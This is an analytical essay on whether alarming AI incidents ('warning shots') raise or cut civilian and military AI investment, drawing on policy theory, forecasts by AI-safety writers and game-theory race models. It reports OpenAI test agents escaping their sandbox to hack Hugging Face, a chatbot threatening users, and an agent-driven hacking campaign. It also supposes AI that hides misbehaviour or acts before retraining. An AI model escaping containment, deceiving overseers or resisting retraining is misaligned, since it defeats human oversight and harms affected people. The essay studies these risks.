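# AI Warning Shots: Do Alarming Incidents Slow or Speed Up Military and Civilian Investment?

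## What counts as a warning shot, and what counts as investment

In discussions of AI risk, a warning shot is a harmful or nearly harmful event, short of the worst case, that could raise concern about a larger danger of the same kind. Some people expect such events to lead to restraint, while others expect them to show what AI can do and so attract more money from companies and armed forces.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this a warning shot "for us and for the world" in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argued in the Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that the company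 was implicitly saying its technology is "powerful and worthy of large investments".

Finding out which of these readings affects budgets requires a way to select events without assuming the answer, and a way to measure investment. The existing vocabulary doesn't help much with selecting events.

### Warning shots, warning signs and fire alarms

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of alarming events from the history of other technologies, separates several terms that people tend to use interchangeably. The narrowest is "warning shot", which covers only a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) by making people more concerned about later catastrophes. AI Impacts took this definition from *Warning shot*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A warning sign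 is any event that raises concern about some category of existential risk, even if it does no harm. A sufficiently persuasive book could be one. A trigger event, a term from the theory of protest, is a shocking and well-publicised incident that vividly shows the public a social problem.

A fire alarm is a separate idea, which comes from Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay starts from how people behave when they suspect a fire. A student alone in a room acts 75% of the time, but people in groups hesitate, which Yudkowsky attributes to fear of looking foolish rather than doubt about the fire. As Grace (2021) restates the argument, an alarm mainly makes it common knowledge (everyone knows that everyone knows) that acting has become socially acceptable. An event could therefore change budgets without giving anyone new information, if it let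 board members or ministers say openly what they already believed.

Under the EA Forum's definition, a catastrophe is a warning shot only if it lowers later risk. This is a flaw when studying spending, because it excludes an event that frightens governments into a race for stronger AI weapons. The claim "warning shots make the world safer" is therefore true by definition.

The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some observers saw the threats as an early sign of AI systems that manipulate people, while others saw an easily patched bug, and people soon set Sydney's lines to music. Sceptics often promise to take AI deception seriously once a warning shot arrives. Gwern considers this promise circular because it commits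 them only to being convinced by whatever convinces them. He adds that early warnings will look amateurish and even endearing, because a system that tries to deceive and fails is by definition not very good at it.

Gwern also insists that nothing bad happens in a warning shot; otherwise it is simply a shot. The EA Forum definition, by contrast, requires a catastrophe. Only the broader definition, which covers harmful and nearly harmful incidents, includes both Sydney and a real disaster.

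A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Gwern describes two opposite responses to near misses: some people see how close the harm came and take the danger more seriously, while others see that nothing happened and push on. People who cite the Cold War's nuclear near misses as proof that nuclear war was never likely are responding in the second way.

Both have some logic behind them. The hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, is roughly the frequency of dangerous moments multiplied by the chance that any one of them ends in disaster. A near miss raises the estimate of the frequency and lowers the estimate of the chance. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that one dangerous moment in ten ends in disaster or one in a hundred, which averages to 5.5%. A single harmless outcome lowers the average only to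 5.3%, while the discovery that dangerous moments happen at all may double or triple the estimated frequency. After twenty harmless outcomes the average is down to 2.2%, which supports the relaxed observer's view. But this reasoning holds only while the technology stays the same, and later AI systems that misbehave will probably be more capable than earlier ones.

Gwern worries that people relax long before the evidence allows it. Engineers call this habit normalisation of deviance. Warnings occur, nothing follows, and people have reasons to ignore them, so they learn how many there were only in the post-mortem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes something similar at OpenAI, which failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

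### Focusing events

Political scientists avoid this circularity with the term "focusing event", which John Kingdon coined in 1984 for a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience that helps a problem get attention. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the wider theory, in which three streams develop separately: problems compete for policymakers' attention; people promote policies as solutions, often before anyone has asked for them; and party strengths, interest groups and the national mood shift. When the streams join, they open a "policy window", a short period in which change is possible. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close before anyone can use them because attention shifts suddenly to another problem, so advocates need a solution ready in advance.

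Thomas Birkland, whose work on disasters made the concept measurable, argued in a workshop paper (Birkland 2018) that Kingdon's original version was too broad. In 1997, he had defined a *potential* focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm to a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. An observer can check each criterion without knowing how anyone responded. The word "potential" leaves open whether a response follows, which is necessary for testing whether such events cause one. Many disasters produce little response.

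DeLeo and colleagues list conditions that make a response more likely, including the event's severity, how people frame it, and the laws and agencies already in place. Suddenness also helps, because officials can treat a sudden event as bad luck and escape blame for failing to prevent it. AI may not meet this condition. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay that grades possible events by their power to provoke restraint, warns of "frog boiling", in which people adjust to each small step and never become alarmed.

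Researchers can measure salience, meaning how much attention an event gets from the people whose decisions matter. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of five diseases in *New York Times* headlines and opening paragraphs, and entries about them in the *Congressional Record*, from 1995 into 2020. COVID-19 greatly affected both counts, yet they found no robust learning that governments could apply to similar hazards. Their data end within the pandemic's first year, too early to capture slow reforms. Still, the finding is a reason to measure an event's effects on attention and action separately.

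Attribution, the public or official judgement that AI caused an event, can also differ from the facts. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* states that people must perceive AI as the cause, but that it isn't critical whether AI really was. A pandemic that someone engineered with a chatbot's help might never count as a warning shot, since investigators may be unable to establish where the pathogen came from, let alone which software assisted. An event can also turn people against a technology that had little to do with it. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events that turned Europeans against genetically modified crops, while rating its relevance to those crops as low.

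People can agree that an AI system caused an incident but blame something other than the system. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, said that OpenAI's agent had "not gone rogue" and had done what its testers asked, by cheating. That interpretation supports better test design much more than it supports a halt in AI development.

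### Kinds of event and the messages they carry

Most writing on warning shots is about accidents, in which a system does harm that nobody intended. Deliberate misuse differs because people can blame a human culprit rather than the system. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* cites a 2025 hacking operation in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did most of the work autonomously. A third kind of warning shot is a rival's display of capability, which may harm nobody. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a drone that beats ten others in a dogfight because an AI system wrote better software for it.

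A display works through a demonstration effect, meaning that others change their behaviour because they see what a technology can do. The closest term in AI Impacts' list is the Sputnik moment, when a country recognises that a competitor has an ability it lacks. Accidents and attacks also have demonstration effects, since a break-in by an AI agent shows that such agents are capable of it.

Any kind of incident can convince people that AI is dangerous, that it is powerful, or that a rival is ahead, so classifying an incident does not determine how people will interpret it. Suppose one country's experimental agent accidentally blacks out part of that country's own power grid. A regulator abroad may see a reason for stricter testing. An investor may notice that an AI agent has done a job that used to take a team of experts. A general in a rival country may conclude that the first country has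 a weapon, whatever its engineers intended.

The message that AI is dangerous is a reason to spend on safety and not to build stronger systems, whereas the message that AI is powerful is a reason to build or buy them. If the message is that a rival is ahead, the natural response is preemption, or acting before the rival does, and a government can do this while sincerely believing in the danger. The conflict is worst where people fear a shared catastrophe, which would harm every competitor whoever caused it, because a country that slows down alone falls behind and is still exposed to its rival's accident.

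Sometimes one statement carries two of the messages. After the 2025 hacking operation, Anthropic asked why it should keep developing and releasing such models. It answered, in a passage quoted in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, that the abilities useful to attackers are also crucial for cyber defence, which turns the danger into an argument for more of the technology. The essay therefore treats "backlash", hostility towards further AI development, as a requirement that an event can fail to meet even when it is shocking and everybody blames AI.

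Which message prevails after an incident depends partly on how hard people push it. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that interest groups often work to expand or contain an issue after a natural disaster or industrial accident. Thickstun accuses OpenAI of doing this with the Hugging Face break-in. His claim is about the company's motives, though, and only spending data can show whether investors acted on the message.

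### Four accounts of investment

"Investment in AI" covers several kinds of investment, which an alarming event could push in opposite directions. Capability investment is money, computing power and staff devoted to making AI systems more powerful or more widely used. Safety investment is the same resources devoted to preventing harm from AI systems. Each can be civilian or military, which gives four categories. A company invests in civilian capability when it trains a larger model, and in civilian safety when it hires people to monitor its agents. An army invests in military capability when it buys AI targeting software, and in military safety when it pays for tests of whether that software misidentifies civilians.

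The table follows an imaginary country that spends $100 billion on AI in the year before an accident.

| Account ($ billion) | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian capability | 80 | 70 |
| Civilian safety | 5 | 18 |
| Military capability | 12 | 14 |
| Military safety | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | **100** | **108** |

Total spending has risen by 8%, but capability spending has fallen from 92 to 84, about 9%, while safety spending has tripled. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the accident attracted money and would miss the fall in capability spending. Within capability spending, the military sum has risen and the civilian sum has fallen, so a single answer to whether the accident slowed or sped up investment would be wrong about one of them.

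Some spending is hard to classify. An AI system that finds security holes so that defenders can patch them prevents harm, but it is also a more capable hacking system. Under the definitions above, developing it counts as capability investment unless the harm it prevents comes from AI. After a wave of AI-assisted attacks, that exception would cover much of this work. Anyone who reports a rise in safety spending should therefore say what the money bought.

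More safety spending doesn't guarantee a proportionate gain in safety, either. Part of the gain can be lost to risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a technology has become safer. For example, a company with better monitoring may give its agents more freedom. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters add public money to existing programmes without any check on whether those programmes work.

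Investment is also different from the pace of AI development. A company can pause a training run for a month while construction continues on its next data centre, and it can use the chips reserved for the run to serve paying customers in the meantime. Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. It often follows contracts signed long before, so capex in the quarter after an accident is weak evidence of the accident's effect. Revised spending plans are better evidence, although a company can revise them again. Development can also speed up without new money if researchers find a cheaper way to train the same model.

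### Departure from the trend

Spending that rises after an event may have been rising anyway. Suppose a country's AI spending grows 40% a year, from 100 to 140 to 196. An alarming accident follows, and the next year spending reaches 245. That is a record, but another year of 40% growth would have brought spending to 274, so the accident may have slowed it.

The test is whether investment departs from its prior trend, and the result depends on which trend one assumes. A straight line through the first and third years gives a forecast of 244 for the fourth, and compared with that forecast the accident had no effect. Three years of data are too few to tell which trend is right. A longer series helps, as does a comparison with spending that the accident should not have affected, such as the same companies' budgets for other products.

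The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows the risk of skipping this step. AI Impacts points out that before the accident, utilities had already cancelled many planned plants and the United States had founded its Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. In its account, the accident reinforced a tightening of the rules that was already under way. Someone who looked only at the decades afterwards, when nobody began building a new nuclear plant in the country, could easily blame the accident.

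Investment can also cause incidents. More spending puts more AI systems in more places, where more of them can go wrong, so alarming events will tend to cluster in years of heavy spending even if they don't influence it. Comparing incident counts with budgets won't show which caused the other, particularly since organisations define, categorise and report AI incidents differently, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) documents.

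The effect may come from a series of incidents rather than any single one. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single disasters tended not to open policy windows, while accumulated experience with the same problem did. If AI follows that pattern, researchers who look for a break in spending after the first incident will find nothing. The break will come after the fourth or fifth, and they will attribute the effect of all the incidents to that one.

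## What AI researchers and commentators have predicted

Most predictions about AI warning shots come from posts and comments on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. Few mention budgets. The writers usually ask whether an incident would slow AI research or whether governments would respond sensibly, so we have to work out what each prediction implies for capability and safety investment before we can test it against spending data.

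### Restraint

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, by the pseudonymous writer lc (2022), makes the boldest forecast of restraint. lc argues that an AI disaster would give politicians and journalists a company to blame, whereas people see a pandemic as a natural event. lc therefore rejects the common argument that governments would do little after an AI disaster because they did little to prevent the next pandemic after COVID-19 killed millions of people. lc considers Three Mile Island a better guide, because the accident got anti-nuclear activists the regulation that made new plants too expensive to build, even though it did not conclusively kill anyone.

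If the media could blame one AI lab for millions of deaths, lc expects AI research to nearly shut down, perhaps along with much of venture capital. lc predicts that the company responsible would at least close its AI research, and that Congress would create an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. When a commenter doubted that such rules would slow dangerous AI much, lc claimed only that they would delay it "a little".

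The nuclear comparison is also weaker evidence than lc needs. Utilities were cancelling plants well before the accident, and a commenter on lc's post pointed out that military nuclear work had largely escaped regulation. The commenter's AI equivalent was a world where the public can no longer buy graphics chips but AI labs carry on. lc's other comparison is with the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included a new Department of Homeland Security and much bigger budgets for the intelligence agencies. An AI disaster that led to a similar response could reduce civilian investment in AI capabilities and increase military investment.

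The response may also depend on the size of the disaster. Another commenter agreed that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation, but thought that weaker AI systems were more likely to cause small disasters, which might not have that effect.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), expects a milder kind of restraint. In a forum exchange early in the COVID-19 pandemic, another participant defined a warning shot as an event that changes the minds of half of current sceptics. Christiano replied that by this standard there would probably never be another warning shot for any existential risk. He expected plenty of events that would meet a lower standard, with AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users, AI soldiers deserting, and the systems then trying to hide what they had done.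 He thought the situation in the AI community would be "radically different" after such failures, even if no AI system ever tried to take over a country. The other participant conceded that a series of minor events could persuade people just as well as a single large one, and was much more likely.

Christiano expected people to work on the problem partly for commercial reasons, since they would need to solve it to make AI useful. His forecast therefore implies more investment in safety without implying less in capabilities. A company that stops its agents from embezzling has a better product to sell, and may build more agents. He also thought the warnings could mislead developers, who might gradually remove every failure they could see and leave only the systems that wait before misbehaving. The outcome would then depend on how far people generalised from the earlier cases.

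A 2026 forum post on preparing for warning shots gives reasons to expect visible failures. Companies frequently retrain and replace their models, so a model that expects to lose its current goals might attempt something drastic before it can succeed. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system could be excellent at hacking and still misjudge an ordinary obstacle. The post also argues that governments rarely regulate hypothetical dangers, but that after a public failure, safety advocates can point to a real event, and pauses or compulsory oversight become easier to discuss. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who made his support for much stronger measures conditional on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

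However, the post predicts only an opportunity for restraint. It says the response could be good or bad, so it recommends that people commit in advance to how they will react. One reader worried about this strategy because safety researchers can raise only so many alarms before everyone stops listening.

### Little change

Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, draws the opposite lesson from COVID-19. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that considers human extinction the likely result of building AI much smarter than people. In early 2021 he was advising effective altruists to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. His test case was a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately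 nothing", even though a ban looked easy because few researchers wanted to do the work, governments often paid for it, and a catastrophic pandemic had just happened. AI is a harder test, he argues, because it has enormous economic forces behind it and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract, so he expects governments to fail that test too.

COVID-19 was the harder test in one respect, though, because nobody has established that a laboratory caused the pandemic. Campaigners therefore had no culprit, which is how lc explains the lack of regulation. Soares and lc would both expect little to happen after a disaster of disputed origin. They disagree about a disaster that people can clearly trace to an AI company, and COVID-19 can't settle that.

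Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied to Soares's post that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at an easier one. COVID-19 is a single example, so he thought there might still be a 10% chance of a sane response to AI. A commenter on the EA Forum copy added that the failure should shock only people who had assumed that governments act rationally and quickly. Kokotajlo wanted to see the best examples of governments handling comparable problems well, and other commenters suggested the bans on chemical weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But one of them recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's finding that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them", and many people want AI. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is a more encouraging example, because many governments wanted them but the United States and the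 Soviet Union both had reasons, and the power, to stop smaller states from getting them.

Other replies questioned the focus on governments, suggesting that a warning shot could persuade AI companies to adopt particular safety techniques and lead more researchers to work on alignment, even if policy stayed the same. This fits Christiano's forecast, and it means stable government budgets wouldn't show that an incident had no effect.

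Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give a different reason to expect little from warning shots. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive, so any survivable disaster will come from a much weaker system. People can then reasonably say that the disaster is not evidence about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares still think a useful response is possible. American officials who already wanted to topple the government of Iraq used the September 11 attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq had little to do with them. Politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to justify banning superintelligence, but only if enough of them already wanted a ban.

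Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI developers could learn much from an accident. When a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, and six of NASA's seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers can't trace failures this way and instead retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, safety investment could rise sharply after an accident but achieve much less than it did at NASA.

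Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that the effect of a warning shot depends mainly on what people believed beforehand. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she writes that an event works as a warning only if people already know that such evidence would confirm the danger, can recognise it quickly, and can tell from it what to do next. She imagines a failed warning in which an AI system kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has calculated that their deaths would minimise costs and suffering. The news emerges one hospital at a time, with one hospital blaming a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the true cause, most people have lost interest, and some of the rest are debating end-of-life care.

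Elmore's example of a successful warning shot is ChatGPT, which alarmed her so much that she left her job in another field and started campaigning. She says she already knew what a computer that could hold a conversation would mean for the pace of AI progress. An investor with different beliefs could have had the same conversation and bought shares in AI companies. Her account thus explains why one event can both increase and reduce investment, although she uses it to argue for educating the public.

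Even a prepared public might not react to an incident together. *Warning shots*, an EA Forum essay on risk and the decline of shared knowledge, argues that political groups now get their information from separate feeds and have different views of what is happening. An incident might therefore never become the common knowledge that makes it safe for officials to act.

### Acceleration

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, thought lc's title was too confident. He thought a warning shot could plausibly delay advanced AI or bring it closer. In a long list of ways it could make matters worse, he included one line saying that it might convince everyone that AI is extremely powerful and that they should invest far more in it. The list also included strict rules slowing the most careful developers but not the reckless ones, frightened people starting to race, and a government banning or nationalising private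 AI and building it instead.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe one form of government takeover, a "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high. Spending data could show a shift like this as a slowdown, because private capital expenditure might fall even if public spending more than replaced it.

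On the EA Forum, Bensinger gave rough numbers for an imagined warning shot in 2023, assuming that advanced AI would otherwise arrive in 2050. He put an 85% chance on no major effect, 12% on the situation becoming much worse, and 3% on it becoming much better, and warned that these were unstable guesses. The 12% covers everything he lists under "worse", so it is not an estimate for a surge of investment alone. Soares also predicts no major effect.

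Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect little restraint, explain more fully how a disaster could attract money. They imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that a more intelligent model would have noticed, which is also an argument for building a more capable system.

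A commenter on Soares's post observed that governments have a lot of inertia and find it easier to do more of what they already do. The United States was already spending heavily on computing and AI research and imposing sanctions on China. The commenter saw this as grounds for hope, since some safety advocates wanted measures of this type. But it also suggests that a frightened government would begin by spending more on AI.

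### Eight criteria for an effective warning

The 2026 essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight criteria that an event must meet to bring about effective restraint.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening |
| Timely | It comes while people can still prevent the larger danger |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression |
| Sudden | Its effects arrive quickly enough to create a shared moment |
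| Unexpected | It differs from what people had predicted |
| Attribution | People see AI as the cause |
| Backlash | People become hostile to further AI development |
| Response availability | Well-placed advocates have a policy ready |

The essay sets a demanding standard for success, since it supports MIRI's call for an immediate halt to work that extends the frontier of general AI capabilities. Barnett and Scher, of MIRI's governance team, describe a halt as a worldwide moratorium that would last until researchers had good reason to think they could resume safely, possibly after decades. They want governments to prepare for this by building an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to monitor AI development and stop it on demand. This preparation would help meet the last criterion, which the essay leaves out of its case studies because that criterion depends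 little on the type of event.

A 20% fall in capability investment would be a very large effect in spending data, but anyone who counts only a halt as success will see it as a failure. The pessimistic forecasts are also less independent than they look, because Soares, Yudkowsky and Bensinger all share MIRI's general outlook. People who believe the final disaster will kill everyone have good reason to discourage others from waiting for a smaller one.

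One of the essay's cases is a cyberattack in which AI helps to disable a service that society depends on. This is likely, since hackers have already disabled such services without AI. In 2015 they cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021 a ransomware attack led the Colonial Pipeline company to suspend fuel deliveries across the south-eastern United States. Hackers have since used AI coding agents to breach nine Mexican government agencies. The cases also show that how visceral an attack feels depends on more than its sophistication. The Colonial hackers never reached the pipeline's control systems, but drivers queued for petrol and the White House intervened. The attacks on the Ukrainian grid were more sophisticated but left little impression outside the security community.

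Surprise is harder to achieve because attacks may worsen gradually, and experts and films have warned of them for years. To surprise people, the damage would have to be exceptional, or the AI's contribution much greater than they thought possible. Attribution looks easier than it would be for a pandemic. In the Mexican breach, the speed at which the code changed revealed that AI agents were involved.

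The cyberattack would probably not cause a backlash against AI. The essay predicts that people would respond by demanding AI systems for defence, and that if a hostile state had carried out the attack, the public would be angry at that state. However, it says that if attacks kept disrupting everyday life, people might stop believing that AI defences could ever keep up, and turn against the technology itself.

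Restraint looks even less likely in the military command case. The main example is the Maven Smart System, which the American military began developing in 2017 to combine data from many sensors and help select targets. An estimated 80,000 personnel use it. According to the essay, image-recognition models made targeting ten times faster, and language models then added a fivefold gain. Much of this is hidden from the public, and the people who can see it have had years to get used to each improvement.

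For the commanders, Maven is a success with no obvious drawback. If a rival matched it, they would want to regain the lead, and the essay cites reports that even sceptical operators lose their doubts once they work with such systems. It makes a similar argument about ground robots. Ukraine's General Staff credits them with reducing casualties by up to 30%, and a public that sees machines destroyed in place of soldiers will want its own army to buy some. Governments that had fallen behind might become hostile, if their intelligence services were good enough to notice, but they could also try to catch up. Game-theory models of technology races examine this second reaction.

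This forecast covers only successes, such as Maven's speed. If a targeting system led an army to bomb its own troops, its commanders would have a reason for caution.

Backlash determines the direction of the response. The criteria from "visceral" to "attribution" determine how much attention an event gets and whether people connect it with AI, and a spectacular drone victory can meet them as easily as a disaster can. An event that meets them all but produces no backlash should raise capability investment more than an event that nobody noticed. Campaigners who want restraint could therefore hurt their cause by making incidents more vivid.

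However, using backlash to predict the response to an incident is circular, because backlash is part of that response. The EA Forum's definition of a warning shot is circular in the same way. The essay's cases suggest some conditions that an observer could check beforehand. Backlash should be weaker if companies can present AI as the remedy or if there is a foreign enemy to blame, and weakest if the people who control the budget gained from the incident.

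### Predictions to test

The forecasts translate into claims about investment that could turn out to be false:

- If lc is right, capability investment falls below its prior trend after a disaster that people can pin on an AI company, and stays on trend after one of disputed origin.
- Christiano's view implies that AI companies raise safety investment after a series of smaller failures, whether or not governments act.
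- If Soares is right, government policy and spending stay close to their earlier course even after a very harmful event with a clear cause.
- Elmore's argument implies that the same event produces more restraint where many people already feared AI and campaigners had a proposal ready.
- If Bensinger's worry is justified, capability investment rises above its trend after a harmful incident that shows how powerful AI is.
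- *Warning shots for AI existential risk* implies that AI-assisted attacks increase spending on AI for defence, and that battlefield successes increase military capability investment, including by rivals.

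## What game-theory models of technology races predict

Several of these forecasts depend on what a company or government expects its rivals to do after an incident. If AI looks more dangerous, a company has a reason to slow down, but also a reason to develop more advanced AI before a less careful rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show which reason is stronger under stated assumptions. Economists and political scientists have used it to model races in which competitors want the same technology and share the risk that it causes a disaster.

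Most of these models predict when a competitor deploys a dangerous technology, or how far it develops one before stopping, but don't include budgets. Their link to capability investment is therefore indirect. A company that plans to deploy sooner needs chips and staff sooner, and one that stops developing needs fewer.

Modelers have to represent an incident as a change in a particular number, such as the damage a disaster would do, its probability or the value of winning. Much of the disagreement about warning shots arises because modelers change different numbers.

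### Why fear of a shared disaster may not slow a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that warning shots will fail to slow the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The model has two competitors, which could be companies or states. Whoever deploys AGI first becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower. Their prospects depend on five quantities:

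- V, the value of AGI that works safely
- I, the leader's cost of deploying it
- S, the follower's share of V
- p, the chance that deployment is safe
- D, the cost of a disaster to each competitor

The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The follower loses D in a disaster even though it deployed nothing, because the disaster is global. A competitor wants to deploy first whenever leading pays better than following. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the value of V at which it is indifferent. The term (1 − p)D appears on both sides, so it cancels:

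(1 − S)pV − I = SpV

V = I / ((1 − 2S)p)

This threshold does not depend on D, a competitor's loss from a disaster. If deploying costs 10, the winner takes everything (S = 0) and deployment has an 80% chance of being safe (p = 0.8), the threshold is 10/0.8 = 12.5. Once AGI is worth more than that, each competitor wants to deploy before the other, whether D is 100 or 200.

A company without rivals would compare deploying with doing nothing, which yields zero. It would deploy only if V exceeded a break-even value of (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p), which is 37.5 when D is 100 and 62.5 when D is 200. Tan calls the range between the threshold and the break-even value the "suicide region", because competitors in this range deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose AGI is worth 50. With D at 100, the leader expects to gain 40 − 20 − 10 = 10. If an incident then raises everyone's estimate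 of D to 200, the leader expects to lose 10. But the follower would expect to lose 40, so both still want to lead, and the incident doesn't delay deployment.

In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI race because a state that refrains from a first strike can expect the peace to continue, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to strike. Tan assumes that a competitor that waits in the AGI race will see its rival deploy.

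A larger D can even speed up deployment if a competitor believes that it is safer than its rival. It then expects leading to reduce the chance of disaster, which adds D times the difference between the two values of p to the advantage of leading. Suppose a company rates its own chance of safe deployment at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75, again with S = 0. Its threshold is (10 − 0.05D)/0.8, which is 6.25 when D is 100 and zero when D is 200. At zero, the company would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep its rival from going first. Both companies can reason this way, even though at most one of them can be the safer one.

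### Which belief the incident changes

Tan's conclusion treats a warning shot as news about D, the damage a catastrophe would do, but an incident is at least as likely to be news about p, the probability of ruin. When a company's agents break out of a test environment, the company learns that its safeguards can fail, not that a global catastrophe would be worse than it had thought. Tan's examples of warning shots include a trading agent that sets off a financial crash and a power-management system that cuts electricity to hospitals. Tan writes that such events would confirm that p is above zero.

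If an incident lowers p from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 20, and competitors who would have deployed an AGI worth 15 now wait. So in this model, a warning shot can slow the race even without a change in the law or an agreement between rivals.

Competitors deploy later because a lower p makes the leader less likely to collect the prize. The fear of disaster still cancels out of their decision, so they would respond identically if a failed deployment were harmless and left them with nothing to sell. The delay is also far too small from society's point of view. With D at 100, the break-even value rises from 37.5 to 120, so the suicide region widens from 25 to 100 despite the delay.

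An incident can also have a demonstration effect, which raises V. When S is zero, competitors deploy if pV exceeds I. If deployment costs 10 and AGI is worth 15, the expected value at p = 0.8 is 12, so they deploy. At p = 0.5 it is 7.5, so they wait. But if the same incident convinces them that AGI is worth 25, the expected value is 12.5 and they deploy after all. When an incident makes AI look both more dangerous and more powerful, the net effect therefore depends on pV. A fall in p from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers pV only if V rises by less than 60%.

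The effect can also differ between the company that had the accident and its rival. Suppose both begin with p = 0.8 and D = 100, and an accident at company A lowers everyone's estimate of A's safety to 0.7. Company A then has more reason to let its rival lead, so A's threshold rises from 12.5 to about 28.6. Company B's threshold falls to zero because it now sees deployment as a way to stop A. Researchers who studied only company A would see its restraint but miss company B's acceleration.

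Tan allows that a severe enough warning shot could work by changing the rules, because a penalty that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel out. If a regulator made the leader liable for an extra 200 after a disaster, twice the disaster's cost D, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deployment stops being harmful to the two competitors taken together. Guaranteeing the follower 40% of the prize would have the same effect. Tan concedes that nobody could put up collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller sums also help. An extra liability of 50 raises the threshold to 25.

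By the same logic, ordinary consequences such as lost customers or lawsuits can deter, because they lower only the payoff of the leader responsible for the accident. Most survivable accidents probably have private consequences of this kind, so they are poor examples of the shared catastrophe in Tan's main result.

### When a larger disaster makes restraint stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, is more hopeful. According to Tan's summary, it finds that mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The race then changes from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, into a coordination game, in which each side prefers to match the other's choice.

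A game of this type with Tan's payoffs shows how both results can be true. The table gives one company's expected payoffs when V is 30, I is 10, S is 0 and p is 0.8. If both companies try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first.

| Disaster cost | Company's choice | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 50 | Wait | 0 | −10 |
| D = 50 | Deploy | 4 | −3 |
| D = 100 | Wait | 0 | −20 |
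| D = 100 | Deploy | −6 | −13 |

When D is 50, each company does better by deploying whatever its rival does, so both deploy and end up with −3, although both would have had zero if they had waited. When D is 100, a company does better by waiting if its rival waits. The threshold is D = 70, where the expected cost of disaster (0.2 × 70 = 14) equals the leader's expected profit. An incident that convinced both companies that D had risen from 50 to 100 would therefore make it possible for both to wait.

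D still cancels out in the last column. If the rival is going to deploy, deploying beats waiting by 7 at either value of D. Racing therefore remains stable even when D is 100, and with a larger D, two companies switch from racing to restraint only if each expects the other to switch as well.

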